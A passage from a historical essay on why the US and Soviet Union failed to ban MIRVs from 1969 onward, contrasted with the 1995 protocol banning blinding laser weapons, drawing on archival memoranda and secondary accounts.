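The forecast assumed that the Soviet Union would solve its accuracy problem within nine years, and it left out American submarine missiles, which would survive such an attack and could be used to retaliate. It did show that once both countries had MIRVs, the country with larger missiles, which was the Soviet Union, would benefit more.

The argument persuaded some people close to Kissinger. Helmut Sonnenfeldt of his staff found the proposal "intriguing", and Laurence Lynn, another aide, came to support it. At a meeting on 19 June, recorded in the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, officials agreed that the next paper on SALT should examine how easily a state could break each possible agreement, which violations would matter and what the United States could do about them. They also agreed that the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs would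 write a separate paper against "Stop Where We Are", to keep objections out of the proposal.

A week later, Laird took a middle position in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. He acknowledged that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but wanted to discuss only whether the United States could eventually accept one. He thought that if it accepted a two-sided moratorium during the talks, the rest could wait. By September he had turned against a ban, arguing that the United States could not reliably monitor Soviet work on ABMs. The Soviet Union might secretly upgrade its many anti-aircraft missiles to intercept warheads, for example, and MIRVs were insurance against that. The objection was serious, but it applied to the ABM half of the bargain, since the United States could see MIRV tests.

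The Joint Chiefs rejected a moratorium outright. They wrote that it "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary", and lacked the protections of a treaty. Yet a moratorium on tests required less trust than most arrangements, because a single observed flight would have exposed a violation. The greater risk was that it would delay the American programme and that political pressure would make it hard to resume testing.

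Nixon settled the matter by limiting what Smith could discuss. At a National Security Council meeting on 25 June he asked for proposals in "smaller bites", while Smith wanted a comprehensive offer from which the United States could retreat if necessary. Smith warned that if an agreement left some weapons unlimited, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". On 21 July Nixon instructed him to explore Soviet intentions without presenting the full range of American alternatives. He did not allow Smith to propose "Stop Where We Are", so nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted it. In August the Senate tied on whether to block Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote against blocking it.

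### Helsinki, November and December 1969

The exploratory round opened in Helsinki on 17 November, fifteen months after the first MIRV test. Shortly before, Smith told Kissinger that suspending MIRV tests was probably the only thing the Soviet Union would regard as a fair exchange for halting its missile build-up. Nixon told his advisers that the delegation must be ready to talk about MIRVs, but in a telephone call with Kissinger on 24 October he had called them the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line". He did not authorise Smith to raise the subject or to explore Soviet views on it.

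Kissinger was also thinking about the Vietnam War. On 28 October he told Laird that a moratorium would "run counter to that other game we are playing", which Kieninger takes to mean the attempt to trade progress on arms control for Soviet help over Vietnam. If so, linkage did more than delay the talks by a few months, because it gave the White House a reason to withhold the most important proposal.

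Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative on the delegation, had different aims from both Smith and the White House. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, describes him as wanting an agreement that limited the growth of strategic forces, while Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal as part of their wider policy towards the Soviet Union and cared little about its details. Nitze did not rule out a MIRV ban, but he mostly wanted the Soviet Union to cut its large land-based missiles, which was another way to reduce the threat to Minuteman. Nixon asked him to report privately on Smith and Rogers, but he declined.

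Soviet delegates did not mention MIRVs either. Smith thought they may have expected Congress to press the Americans to raise the subject first. They may also have thought the United States should begin, since it was about to deploy MIRVs and the Soviet Union was not. Most American observers believed that the Soviet side wanted a complete ban on ABMs. Sonnenfeldt reasoned that this "leads logically to a ban on MIRVs". By the time the round ended on 22 December, more of the test programme had been completed.

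### The offers of April 1970

By the spring of 1970, even supporters of a ban were prepared to leave it until later. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum of 13 March, Ronald Spiers (1970) argued that a MIRV ban with very low ABM levels would serve American security best. But he advised moving first towards a limited agreement on numbers that would curb the SS-9, while keeping the ban open as an option and probing the Soviet position. At that pace the test programme would probably have ended before the delegates took up MIRVs.

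*National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (Kissinger, 1970) set out four options for the president to consider. The first allowed MIRVs and an ABM system on the scale of Safeguard. The second allowed MIRVs but either banned ABMs or limited them to a system around each capital. The third kept the second's ABM limits but banned MIRVs. The fourth called for large phased reductions and allowed MIRVs. Garthoff, now on the delegation's staff, turned these into an 82-page paper in three days and labelled them A to D.

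The National Security Council discussed the paper on 8 April without reaching a decision. Kissinger later compared the meeting to a stylised Kabuki play because each department used the same facts to reach a different conclusion. On 9 April the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a nonbinding resolution by Brooke, which called on the president to propose that both countries immediately suspend deployment of all offensive and defensive strategic weapons. A year earlier Brooke had asked for a halt to testing, which the United States could verify from outside the Soviet Union. The resolution instead covered deployment, which nobody could verify for MIRVs without inspectors.

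On 11 April, five days before the talks resumed in Vienna, Nixon told the delegation that he favoured Option D. Thompson objected that the Soviet Union would never agree to scrap so many newly built missiles. Kieninger writes that Nixon then let Kissinger choose and that Kissinger selected Option B. The letter B must be a mistake, because Option B permitted MIRVs and the proposal Kieninger goes on to describe would have banned them, which only Option C did. The other terms also fit, since a freeze at the American total of 1,710 missiles went with Option C and annual cuts of 100 launchers over seven years went with Option D. The delegation presented both, first C and then D.

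On MIRVs, the two sides offered the following:

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Deployment was the only stage that both offers would have banned, but checking that ban required inspectors, and the Soviet Union refused to allow them. The American offer also banned tests, which was the only ban either side could check from outside, but by then the American programme was nearly complete. If both sides had stopped testing in April 1970, the United States would have had a weapon it largely trusted, the right to manufacture it and a stock ready for use if the agreement collapsed, while the Soviet Union would have had no tested MIRV. Under the Soviet offer, Soviet engineers could have gone on testing until they caught up, and the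 United States would have had to trust that Soviet factories were not making the weapon.

Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to satisfy Congress but be refused by the Soviet government, and demanded inspections for that reason. Their private remarks in 1969 support this. A ban on deployment did need inspections, so the demand was not simply a pretext. But a ban on tests did not need them, and an administration that wanted an agreement could have offered a test ban alone. The Soviet government also showed little sign of wanting a ban, and historians still dispute why the two sides never agreed on one.

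The Soviet Union also objected that the American proposal counted Soviet land-based missiles but not American aircraft in Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory, and it rejected the package. Sonnenfeldt had threatened to leave Kissinger's staff, complaining in a letter of 13 April that Kissinger had shut him out of the substantive preparations. The source notes to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* record this complaint and Smith's request on 20 May for new instructions so he could explore Soviet reactions to changes in the American position.

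The first Minuteman III missiles went on alert while officials in Washington argued over the reply. On 8 July one of Kissinger's aides wrote that the latest forecast of the strategic balance was so bleak that one might wonder why the United States would want an agreement. The United States dropped the MIRV ban from its new proposal of 4 August.

### Signature without a limit on MIRVs

After August 1970 the talks concentrated on ABMs and numbers of launchers. That December the Soviet Union proposed an agreement on ABMs alone, but the United States insisted on some limit on offensive missiles as well. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced a compromise to work on an ABM agreement and settle certain measures on offensive weapons alongside it. The delegations held 127 sessions in all, according to *SALT and the Strategic Balance* (Barnaby 1972). Before the end they had produced only two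 technical agreements, both in September 1971, on preventing accidental nuclear war and improving the hot line between the capitals, and neither affected any weapon.

The Vietnam War nearly stopped the signing. On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam launched a large offensive against the South. The United States responded by bombing around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, where American bombers accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships, according to the Nixon Foundation. Nixon considered giving up the summit and the arms agreements rather than negotiate in Moscow while South Vietnam collapsed. Kissinger went to Moscow secretly in late April and reported that he did not believe the Soviet leaders were colluding directly with Hanoi. They seemed embarrassed by the offensive and wanted the summit for reasons that had little to do with Vietnam. They went ahead with it, and Nixon and the Soviet leader,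 Leonid Brezhnev, signed the agreements on 26 May. Nixon had wanted to make arms control wait for progress in Vietnam, but the two governments kept the war and the agreements separate.

The ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. This nearly removed the missile-defense threat that MIRVs were meant to overcome, but the United States continued to deploy them. The agreement on offensive missiles froze the number of launchers, including 1,054 on land for the United States and 1,607 for the Soviet Union, according to Kieninger. During the talks the Soviet Union had raised its land-based force from about 1,000 to about 1,500. Both governments thus kept building the weapons they most wanted while they negotiated, and the agreement did little to take those weapons away.

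American officials counted on warheads to make up for having fewer launchers. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the 1,710 American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 on the Soviet side. Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the five years of the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs, a calculation he later regretted. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), an American briefing paper prepared for the summit, listed, among the criticisms officials should expect, that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in missiles.

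## After MIRVs were deployed, 1972 to 2026

The second phase of SALT opened in Geneva on 21 November 1972. The United States was still fitting MIRVs to its own missiles, and its officials now wanted to stop the Soviet Union from doing the same. They worried most about throw weight, the total load a missile can lift towards its targets. A missile with more throw weight can carry more warheads or heavier ones. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, gives the throw weight of the Soviet SS-18, the planned replacement for the SS-9, as about 16,000 pounds. James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in July 1973, put this at eight times the load of Minuteman III.

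### The freeze Brezhnev refused

By the spring of 1973 Kissinger wanted limits on MIRVs. He warned Nixon in April that unlimited deployment would strengthen the Soviet Union and might eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. His staff prepared several options, and he preferred a ban on MIRVs for all land-based missiles except the 350 Minuteman missiles the United States had already fitted with them. The Soviet Union would have had no MIRVs on land but would have kept its lead in launchers. Both countries could have put MIRVs on submarines.

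In May Kissinger proposed a freeze to Brezhnev at Zavidovo, the Politburo's hunting estate, and Brezhnev rejected it. In August Kissinger told Schlesinger that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward", according to a transcript that Kieninger found. The Joint Chiefs and the deputy defence secretary, William Clements, disliked the freeze because they wanted the Soviet Union to accept equal numbers of launchers before the United States agreed to any limit on MIRVs.

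The Soviet Union successfully tested its first MIRV that same month, five years after the first American test, and began deploying MIRVs in 1974. Moscow now had even less to gain from a freeze. In September two of Kissinger's aides, Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, pointed out that every MIRV option under study would let the United States finish its planned Minuteman and Poseidon programmes. If Washington wanted to stop new Soviet missiles, they wrote, it would have to limit some of its own actual programmes. Kissinger privately considered giving up the B-1 bomber or the Trident submarine, but the Pentagon refused to curtail any programme under way.

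The United States still sought an advantage in MIRVs in its 1974 offers. In March Kissinger proposed that the Soviet Union have more launchers and the United States more MIRVs, but Brezhnev insisted on equal MIRV limits. At the summit that summer Nixon offered to extend the 1972 agreement by two years, with 1,100 MIRVed launchers for the United States and 700 for the Soviet Union, but the Soviet side rejected that too.

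### The Vladivostok ceiling

Gerald Ford, who succeeded Nixon in August 1974, met Brezhnev at Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November. They agreed that each country could have 2,400 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. The limits were to last until 1985. Brezhnev also dropped his demand for compensation for American aircraft based in Europe. His motives remain unclear, though Kieninger suggests he may have wanted to help Ford against domestic critics of better relations with Moscow.

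The ceiling required almost no change to American plans. Shortly before the summit, Kissinger had listed the planned force as 1,000 land-based missiles, 496 Poseidon missiles, 240 Trident missiles and 240 B-1 bombers. The Pentagon planned for 550 of the land-based missiles to be Minuteman IIIs. Together with the Poseidons and Tridents, these made 1,286 missiles with MIRVs, 34 fewer than the ceiling allowed. Ford defended the agreement by saying it held the Soviet Union below the level American intelligence expected without one.

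The agreement also capped missiles but not warheads. *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) estimates that the United States and the Soviet Union each had roughly 2,200 warheads on land-based missiles in 1975. By 1980 the American number had not changed, but the Soviet Union had 5,630 warheads on about 1,400 missiles.

To enforce even this ceiling, each side needed a way to count MIRVed missiles using satellites and radars. The United States proposed that once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as MIRVed, whatever it carried. If any submarine in a class carried MIRVs, the whole class would count. The rule overcounted, because the Soviet Union had built single-warhead versions of its SS-17 and SS-18. American negotiators therefore offered to exempt SS-18 bases that had no support equipment for MIRVs. They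 also wanted to ensure that the rules did not count their own single-warhead Minuteman II as MIRVed, because that might have forced the United States to give up some Minuteman IIIs.

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna in June 1979, and it kept the rule of counting missiles by type. Flight tests could have supported a ban on MIRVs in 1969, but by 1979 they only showed which missiles counted toward the ceiling.

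### Cruise missiles and the Backfire

Negotiators took more than four years to turn the Vladivostok terms into a treaty, mainly because Ford and Brezhnev had not agreed on how to treat two weapons. One was the cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that flies low to avoid radar and can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. By 1975 Schlesinger wanted it for bombers attacking the Soviet Union, for limited nuclear strikes from ships and for conventional war.

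The Vladivostok terms counted each missile on a heavy bomber towards the total if its range exceeded 600 kilometres. The United States maintained that the rule covered only ballistic missiles. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, told Kissinger in August 1975 that Moscow could not accept "11,000 free warheads" on air-launched cruise missiles. He said the Politburo had hoped to cut military spending but would now need more money for air defences and its own cruise missile programme. Dobrynin was bargaining, but his complaint is plausible because the Soviet Union had no comparable programme. The Pentagon welcomed the Soviet alarm, and Clements boasted that the projects "drive them up the wall".

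The other weapon was the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that American officials thought could reach the United States on a one-way flight. Brezhnev insisted that it was for regional missions and, according to Kissinger, "exploded" over the subject when he met Ford in Helsinki in July 1975. An American medium bomber, the FB-111, had similar performance. If negotiators counted the Backfire, they would probably have to count the FB-111 too, and the Soviets could then reopen the question of American aircraft in Europe.

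In January 1976 the Pentagon backed a package that counted the Backfire and, in return, placed ships armed with cruise missiles under the MIRV ceiling. While Kissinger was in Moscow, Admiral James Holloway, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Ford that the navy had no programme to put cruise missiles on surface ships. Ford replied, "I am dumbfounded by what you are saying today."

Donald Rumsfeld, Schlesinger's successor, then proposed signing an agreement on the main long-range weapons and leaving the Backfire and cruise missiles to later talks, with temporary restraints on both. Brezhnev rejected this in March 1976, and the talks stalled until Carter took office. The 1979 settlement also postponed part of the problem. A protocol barred deployment of long-range cruise missiles on land and at sea until the end of 1981, and Brezhnev gave a separate written assurance about the Backfire.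 After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate the following month to postpone its vote, and the treaty never entered into force.

### START II

In 1983 Kissinger wrote that the only adequate solution was "to seek to eliminate multiple warheads". On 3 January 1993, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but allowed them on submarines. Verification was much easier than it had been in 1969, because the 1991 START treaty let inspectors count the warheads on deployed missiles.

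START II never entered into force. The US Senate approved it in January 1996 by 87 votes to 4. The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, repeatedly put off its vote, partly in protest at NATO expansion and American military action in Iraq and Kosovo. The Duma approved the treaty on 14 April 2000, on condition that the United States keep the ABM Treaty and ratify a 1997 addendum on which missile defences that treaty allowed. The Senate never ratified the addendum. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

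If the ban had been ratified sooner, it would have been in force for a few years, but it would probably still have collapsed, because Russia saw MIRVs as its answer to American missile defences.

The United States removed its land-based MIRVs anyway. By 2005 it had retired the Peacekeeper, a ten-warhead missile, and in 2010 it decided to leave one warhead on each Minuteman III to give both sides less reason to strike first. The air force finished removing the extra warheads in June 2014. Russia did not do the same, and in 2010 it had 331 land-based missiles with about 1,100 warheads.

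### After New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. Each country could decide how to distribute its warheads within those limits. Some American coverage, including Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles*, wrongly describes the treaty as allowing only one warhead on each land-based missile.

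New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two countries negotiated, but Donald Trump declined, as Daryl Kimball recounts in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. That understanding would have run out in August even if both governments honoured it.

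The United States can now put several warheads back on its land-based missiles without breaking any treaty. The air force is ready to do so if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, though some missiles would need new buses to carry the warheads, and the time and cost are unclear. On 3 March 2026 the air force launched an unarmed Minuteman III with two test re-entry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. It had already flown three on one missile in both 2023 and 2024. The air force has deliberately left open how many warheads Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman, will carry, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Keeps Multiple-Warhead Option Open for Sentinel ICBM*.

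Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. On 19 November 2026 he met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

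Kimball wants the nuclear powers to freeze their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. Without inspectors, such a promise would be as hard to check as a ban on MIRV deployment was in 1970, and Russia stopped accepting New START inspections in 2023.

### Why the two powers did not ban MIRVs

Soon after the Vladivostok meeting, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. In his 1983 *Time* essay, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, he put more of the blame on technology. He wrote that advocates had played down how far technology was overtaking arms control, and that multiple warheads had made limits on launchers obsolete.

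He gave three reasons for going ahead with MIRVs. They were the only new offensive programme that Congress had funded, the administration doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones, and the Soviets had ignored hints about a ban. Congress was hostile to military spending, as the tied Senate vote on Safeguard in 1969 showed. The doubts about accuracy were probably sincere, since even in 1972 the Joint Chiefs judged a successful strike on Minuteman "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The claim about hints is much weaker, because Nixon had not let his delegation raise MIRVs in Helsinki, and the Soviets offered a ban of their own in April 1970.

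In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, argues that every key participant, including Kissinger, knew that MIRVs would bring many more warheads, vulnerable silos and a faster arms race, and that hard-liners in Washington and Moscow wanted freedom of action. American forecasts support his first point. In 1969, ACDA forecast 3,200 warheads on the largest Soviet missiles, and by 1980 those missiles carried more than 3,000.

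Krepon also has good evidence about Washington's motives. John McCloy, who chaired an advisory committee on arms control, told Nixon in 1970 that the United States could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors, but Nixon kept demanding inspections. In 1985 Laird defended MIRVs as a cheap way to modernise American missiles and a hedge against Soviet defences, which suggests a deliberate choice. The evidence about Moscow is thinner. The Soviet Union refused inspections, wanted to go on testing in 1970 and rejected the 1973 freeze, but a country that wanted to catch up before accepting limits would have done the same.

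William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I and said it damaged American security. But in his 1987 memoir he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on ABMs through the Pentagon, and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. The Pentagon's conduct in 1973 supports his doubt, since it resisted even a freeze that would have left only the United States with land-based MIRVs. Yet the Pentagon had accepted the ABM Treaty, and Krepon notes that Nixon was also willing to offend hawks over China. Nixon never seriously tried to get a MIRV ban through. The *SALT II* history attributes his decision to negotiate at all to the arrival of strategic parity, and he told the Joint Chiefs in August 1971 that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves."

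Technology explains the later failures better than the first one. After August 1973 the Soviet Union had a tested MIRV, and the United States could offer little to make it stop. In 1969 the White House could still have proposed a test ban without inspections.

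## The ban on blinding lasers, 1973 to 1998

The talks on blinding lasers produced a ban before any army had fielded the weapon in significant numbers, whereas the MIRV talks ended with MIRVs in service and no limit on them. The US Army had signed its first production contract for blinding lasers only six weeks before the ban.

The weapons were low-energy lasers aimed at people, or at the sights and sensors they use. The cornea and lens focus visible and near-infrared light on a tiny spot of the retina, increasing its intensity about 100,000 times. A strong pulse burns the retina and causes bleeding inside the eye, and doctors cannot reverse the damage. A weaker pulse only dazzles. The effect depends partly on distance, so a laser that dazzles at one range will permanently blind at a closer one. Binoculars gather more light and make the injury worse.

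Armies began using lasers in the mid-1960s to measure the distance to targets, and later used them to guide bombs and missiles. Many of these devices work at wavelengths that reach the retina. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), which called for a ban, acknowledged that some of them differ little from laser weapons in their technical specifications. It proposed distinguishing the two by function, since a rangefinder helps another weapon hit its target while a laser weapon does the damage itself. Outsiders can count missile silos from space, but they could not have checked this distinction.

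### Two decades of Swedish proposals

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973 (Arkin 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). Government experts discussed laser weapons at Lucerne in 1974 and at Lugano in 1976, and some thought nobody was likely to develop them soon. Yet between 1975 and 1976 two American companies, Martin Marietta and Sanders Associates, received military contracts to develop laser weapons for attack helicopters (Peters 1996, *Blinding Laser Weapons*). A few states raised the subject again at the conference that wrote the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) between 1978 and 1980, but dropped it for lack of support.

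In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked the International Conference of the Red Cross, which governments attend, to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. A few states interested in the weapons objected. Most of the others knew nothing of the research and thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account by a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the later negotiations. Sweden tried again at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987, and at disarmament meetings in Geneva and New York in 1988, also without success.

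American military lawyers treated these failures as evidence that the weapons were lawful. In September 1988 the army's chief lawyer approved a memorandum, reprinted in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, which argued that a new rule would be unnecessary if blinding were already illegal. It also argued that soldiers may lawfully kill their enemies, and that bullets and shell fragments also blind people and often kill them. A ban would lead to odd results, since a laser aimed at a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, but nobody could aim one at a soldier walking ten metres away. The law of war accepts similar oddities elsewhere, though. It forbids attacks on civilians but tolerates some civilian deaths in attacks on military targets.

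The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to assess whether the weapons were realistic and how much harm they would do. The first brought together laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers. The second studied the weapons and the injuries, and the third compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban said it was better to be blinded than killed. Conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, whereas blinded soldiers never do. Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting, in April 1991, in a personal capacity. They disagreed on whether existing law prohibited blinding, but the great majority wanted a specific rule and recommended a new CCW protocol.

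### The weapons programmes

By 1995 the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons, by some estimates, without fully fielding one. In 1983 it cancelled a laser designed to be mounted on vehicles and helicopters, and in 1986 it cancelled another helicopter system. The army sent prototypes of two later weapons, the vehicle-mounted Stingray and the hand-held Dazer, to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them.

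Other countries were working on laser weapons too. Human Rights Watch listed reported programmes in France, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Germany. Britain had put a dazzling laser on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it. In 1987 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, warned that the Soviet Union could deploy low-power lasers against soldiers. In 1989 the two governments agreed to avoid dangerous uses of lasers near each other's forces in peacetime. Peters lists four incidents between Soviet ships and American aircraft that autumn, one of which injured a crew member's eyes, and considers them violations in spirit, although the agreement took effect only in January 1990.

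Doswald-Beck calls the resulting protocol the first since 1868 to prohibit a weapon before anyone had used it in battle. But the 1899 ban on gas shells also came before the weapon was in practical use. The claim may also be wrong about lasers. An American military intelligence centre thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, though those lasers may not have been built as weapons. Peters makes the safer claim that the ban came before the weapon was widely deployed.

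### The route to Vienna

In February 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly because of public anger over landmines. Sweden lobbied persistently until the other governments left room in the preparatory documents for a new protocol, although the documents did not mention lasers. The experts who prepared the conference did not discuss lasers until the third of their four meetings, in August 1994.

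Sweden proposed a ban on using lasers with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging eyesight. The ICRC wanted to ban blinding with any weapon, and proposed the words "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited." Several states would accept only a rule about lasers. At the fourth meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed one. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate lasers would outweigh "any arguable humanitarian benefits". The conference was likely to require consensus, so the United States could probably have blocked the protocol alone.

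By then, two weapons were nearly on the market. At an arms fair in the Philippines that spring, the Chinese state company Norinco offered the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser that weighed about 33 kilograms. According to its leaflet, one major use was "to injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant". Norinco claimed the weapon could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres and temporarily blind people at ten.

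The other weapon was the American Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. The army described it as a device for finding and jamming enemy optical equipment, but said it could also burn out a retina at 3,000 feet, or about 900 metres. Army lawyers had written in 1994 that a ban on weapons intended solely to blind would not affect the LCMS, because they considered its effect on people secondary.

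Doswald-Beck thinks that news of the two weapons helped the campaign for a ban, because officials could no longer dismiss them as a distant prospect. In February 1995 President Clinton told members of Congress that negotiating on lasers would distract from landmines. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, which led the Pentagon to begin a high-level review. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to William Perry, the defence secretary, asking for a ban on deliberate blinding with lasers.

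On 31 August the army awarded Lockheed Sanders a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS weapons and 25 low-power training versions, though Arkin gives a smaller order of 20 systems for $12 million. The army planned to send the 50 weapons to operational units for further testing and to buy about 2,500 in all. On 1 September Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban their use.

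The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. China had not taken a public position, but on the second day its delegate said it was ready to negotiate. Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who chaired the committee on lasers, set aside only four half-days because landmines took priority. The committee settled the text on 5 October. The same day, John White, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the army to end the LCMS programme, five weeks after the contract. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

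### Articles 1 to 4

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, which means the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The phrase "specifically designed" came from Perry's policy. France took it to mean that blinding had to be the weapon's only purpose, while the United States said one purpose among several was enough. At the ICRC's urging, the committee settled the question by adding "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

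The article also forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone. Austria had argued that a party might otherwise sell them to a state outside the protocol, which could then use them. Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and Hoffmann agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. States may therefore still develop, make and store blinding lasers.

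Article 2 was the hardest to agree on. The experts' draft would have prohibited the use of laser beams to blind people "as a method of warfare", which would have covered a soldier who deliberately misused a laser rangefinder. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that they should worry more about the victims of blinding, and proposed to prohibit orders to blind. China objected that this would leave out a soldier acting without orders. The final article requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against causing permanent blindness when they use any laser system, including by training their forces. It does not include the direct prohibition on blinding that most delegations would have accepted.

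Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental or collateral effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Delegates added that last phrase in private talks on the evening of 3 October. The exemption makes sense for a laser that disables a camera and happens to hit a bystander. But binoculars and gunsights pass the beam straight into the user's eye, so the laser injures the person and leaves the equipment undamaged. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is deliberate and that the exemption cannot cover it. Peters agrees on the principle but calls the clause a significant exemption. Article 1 protects only unenhanced vision, so a government could argue that the protocol lets it fire lasers at people using binoculars.

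Article 4 defines blindness as permanent if it is irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling. The threshold is vision below 20/200 in both eyes, meaning a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. A specialist invited by the ICRC told delegates that doctors had developed this measure largely for cataracts, which blur sight, while lasers destroy parts of the retina. The delegates kept it because it was the only internationally recognised measure. Under this definition, the ban does not cover lasers that only dazzle.

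The protocol has no verification provisions. Austria had proposed an article that only asked parties to consult each other about problems, but the committee dropped it for lack of time. Delegates also meant the ban to apply in civil wars. They planned to copy the wording from the revised landmine rules, but the landmine talks broke down before they could.

### The weapons after the ban

On 1 November 1995 an American army lawyer wrote that the protocol prohibited only the mass blinding of soldiers, so using a laser to blind one person was still lawful. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans objected, and in May 1996 Perry rejected the lawyer's interpretation. He acknowledged that the protocol allowed research and production but wrote that the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using".

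The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The United States had not yet joined. On 29 July, Human Rights Watch warned in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998) that the US military appeared to be turning earlier weapons, including the LCMS, into dazzlers. The army had cancelled its purchase of the LCMS, but the technology may have continued under another name.

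The evidence about the Chinese laser is weaker. In 1996 Doswald-Beck reported indications that Norinco had taken it off the market, but the protocol provided no way to confirm this. In December 2015, according to Popular Science's *Chinese Soldiers Have Laser Guns*, the Chinese military's newspaper announced that soldiers were carrying new laser guns. The guns were ostensibly meant for use against the optics of drones and armoured vehicles, which Article 3 appears to allow.

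### Why the ban succeeded

Part of the explanation is that senior American officers did not much want the weapon. Perry found little support among them for blinding as a tactic, and Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The weapon's operator needs a clear line of sight and cannot easily tell whether the beam has hit. In a 1997 message to senators, Clinton said the armed forces did not need blinding lasers (U.S. Senate, *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention*, 1997). But the Marine Corps wanted a laser weapon to counter enemy lasers and ranked it fourteenth among 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat.

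The narrow definition also made agreement easier because it left out rangefinders and target markers, which armies used every day and would not have given up. Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry's wording protected the LCMS too and would let every American laser programme continue. The cancellation of the LCMS five weeks later counts against this suspicion, since the army's lawyers had already prepared an argument for keeping the weapon.

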